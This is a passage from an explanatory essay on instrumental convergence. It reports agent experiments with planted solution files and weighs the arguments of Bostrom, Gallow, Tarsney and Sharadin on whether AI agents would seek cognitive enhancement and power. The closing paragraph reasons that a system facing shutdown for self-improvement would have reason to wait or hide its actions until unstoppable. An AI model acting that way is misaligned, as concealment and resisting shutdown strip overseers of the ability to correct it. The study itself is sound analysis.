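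What an agent writes may not reveal everything that affected its choice, but a further test supports the same conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs. When the researchers asked it, just after it had first seen the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the solution in 53%. When they told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. An agent that preferred not to know would presumably have resisted these prompts. By contrast, many people in the dictator games knew which button would reveal the stranger's payment and still didn't press it.

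More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution, although it can make models less accurate on other tasks. The model used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs with little reasoning and in 37% when it reasoned the most. Giving agents a file-editing tool helped them complete more software repairs but made them less likely to use the solutions they found, perhaps because they went straight to a routine they had learned for the tool.

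Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar drawback. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them in a single attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a wider range of work. But like the flies bred for learning, it did worse in other ways. It was less likely to use the planted solutions (3.7% against 6.3%), and it solved slightly fewer tasks when given ten attempts.

Engländer and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none of these is among today's most capable. Newer models may notice more. But the researchers also tried three ways of training a model to follow up on unexpected discoveries, and none worked.

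### Would most agents want to be cleverer?

The evidence so far concerns present-day systems, while Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is mainly about much more capable ones. He lists cognitive enhancement among the means that agents with very different goals would share. He makes a stronger claim about an agent with nearly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else and let it shape the future as it liked, so Bostrom argues that a rational agent in this position would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

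Both conditions matter. Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and an upgrade would interrupt the calculation for ten days and then double its speed. The upgrade is worth having if the agent expects to run for more than 20 days. Gallow gives the contrasting example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to become more intelligent would only delay the delivery.

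Gallow adds that something may be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things at little cost. Gallow argues that this assumes something about what the superintelligence wants, because a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want.

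To avoid such assumptions, Gallow supposes that Sia's desires are random. He gives each possible history of the world a number for how much she wants it, and makes three assumptions about these numbers:

1. Before we know anything about her, we expect her to want every history equally.
2. She is as likely to want a history more than expected as to want it less, by any given amount.
3. How much she wants some histories tells us nothing about how much she wants others.

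He then proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. She is therefore as likely to prefer enhancing her mind as leaving it as it is.

With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known history, and two others each lead to one of four histories with equal probability. The value of the certain act is one random number, while the value of each other act is an average of four, which varies less. The certain act is therefore more likely than either of the others to be the best or the worst of the three. If the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow thinks this counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer.

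He also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires unchanged and towards acts that give her more choices later. But he concludes that we should not think she is more likely than not to seek cognitive enhancement.

### Long plans and reusable means

Readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, objected that his central result leaves out the reason for becoming cleverer, which is to be in a better position later. The result compares complete plans, but convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose Sia can bring about any of three histories as she is, or any of nine others if she improves herself first. Gallow's result implies that each of the twelve is equally likely to be the one she wants most. Nine of them begin with self-improvement, so there is a 75% chance that she will improve herself.

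Gallow partly accepts this objection, since he thinks the agent would be biased towards acts that give it more choices later, and this is an example. But he replies that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which the agent would be biased against, and that he doesn't know which bias would be larger.

The critics also reject his assumption that Sia's desires for different histories are independent. Agents usually value similar outcomes similarly, and self-improvement can then help even if it doesn't give them more options. Suppose an agent has ten days to turn a dial from 0 towards a target anywhere from −100 to 100. It can turn the dial by 1 a day, or spend the first day improving itself and then turn it by up to 2 a day. Improving itself lets it get as far as 18 instead of 10. This brings it closer to the 90% of targets that are more than 10 away from zero, and it can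 reach the rest either way.

If the agent had only one day, it would waste it by improving itself, and if it had two, it would gain nothing. Self-improvement helps only when the agent has enough time to use the improvement repeatedly. Under Gallow's assumptions, though, an agent that wants the dial at 60 is as likely to prefer 10 to 18 as 18 to 10. His agents are therefore very unlike what people ordinarily call goal-directed. The critics have the better case on this point, at least for agents with long-term goals about the world.

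*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and an agent can open one of two doors. If the coin shows heads, the left door leads to outcome X and the right door to Y. If it shows tails, the outcomes are swapped. Without seeing the coin, the agent has an even chance of X or Y whichever door it opens, but if it looks first, it can choose either outcome with certainty. So an agent gains by looking whether it prefers X or Y, unless it is indifferent between them.

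Tarsney argues that free information never reduces the range of probabilities an agent can bring about, because the agent can always ignore it. The same is true of free improvements that let the agent learn more from the evidence it already has. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an act that strictly widens this range. If the act widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk or sacrifice to do so.

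This is essentially Good's theorem applied to an agent whose goals we don't know, and it has the same exceptions. Tarsney admits that information is almost never free, and that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can rank them without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which gives some support to Bostrom's special case.

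### Cleverer than what?

Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for convergence leave out a comparison. He argues that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some alternative action would. Bostrom holds that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal. This is plausible if the alternative is to acquire nothing, but it is not alarming, because an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. The claim is often false if the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount. For example, a million dollars is no better than one dollar for Sharadin's goal of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop.

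Sharadin makes this argument about resources, but it also applies to intelligence. Almost any agent would do better with some intelligence than with none, but it would not need much to buy gum. Bostrom gives a partial reply in a footnote about an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would help less than the last but would never be quite useless, so the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing by doing so. If it had to give up anything significant, it would soon stop.

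Sharadin's objection therefore limits the general thesis more than the special case, because an agent with unbounded goals can always use more. Whether anyone will build such an agent is a separate question. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but acknowledges that training her for a task might make her want to do it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's result, claiming that some arguments about power-seeking may depend on technical assumptions about how developers build a system.

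### Which exceptions would remain?

Even an agent in Bostrom's special case would have no use for information that could not affect its decisions. It might need expert advisers less, since none would be better than it at most things, but it could still leave routine work to simpler systems.

The time spent on self-improvement would still matter. Suppose the agent with the dial has ten days and can at first turn the dial by 1 per day, and each day it spends improving itself adds 1 to that rate. If it spends k days on improvement, it can turn the dial by (10 − k) × (1 + k) in total. The total peaks at 30, when it spends four or five days on improvement. Any more improvement takes more time than it saves. If a rival were close to superintelligence, delay would do more harm, but falling behind would also be more dangerous.

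The agent might also doubt whether an upgrade would preserve its goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the upgrade would change them and make the agent fail completely by its present standards. If the agent wants to complete a single task, and the upgrade would otherwise raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%, its overall chance would fall to 0.9 × 99% = 89.1%, so it should decline. If it wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and the upgrade would otherwise let it compute ten times as many, it would compute nine times as many on average, so it should accept. An agent with unbounded goals may therefore accept risks that an agent with a modest goal would refuse.

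An agent might want ignorance for its own sake if its designers or an accident of training gave it that goal. The goal of calculating pi gives an agent no reason to want this.

Other agents' reactions would matter most to an artificial agent before it had gained an advantage over them. If developers would shut down a system they saw making itself cleverer, the system would have reason to wait or to hide what it was doing. It would no longer have that reason once nobody could stop it.
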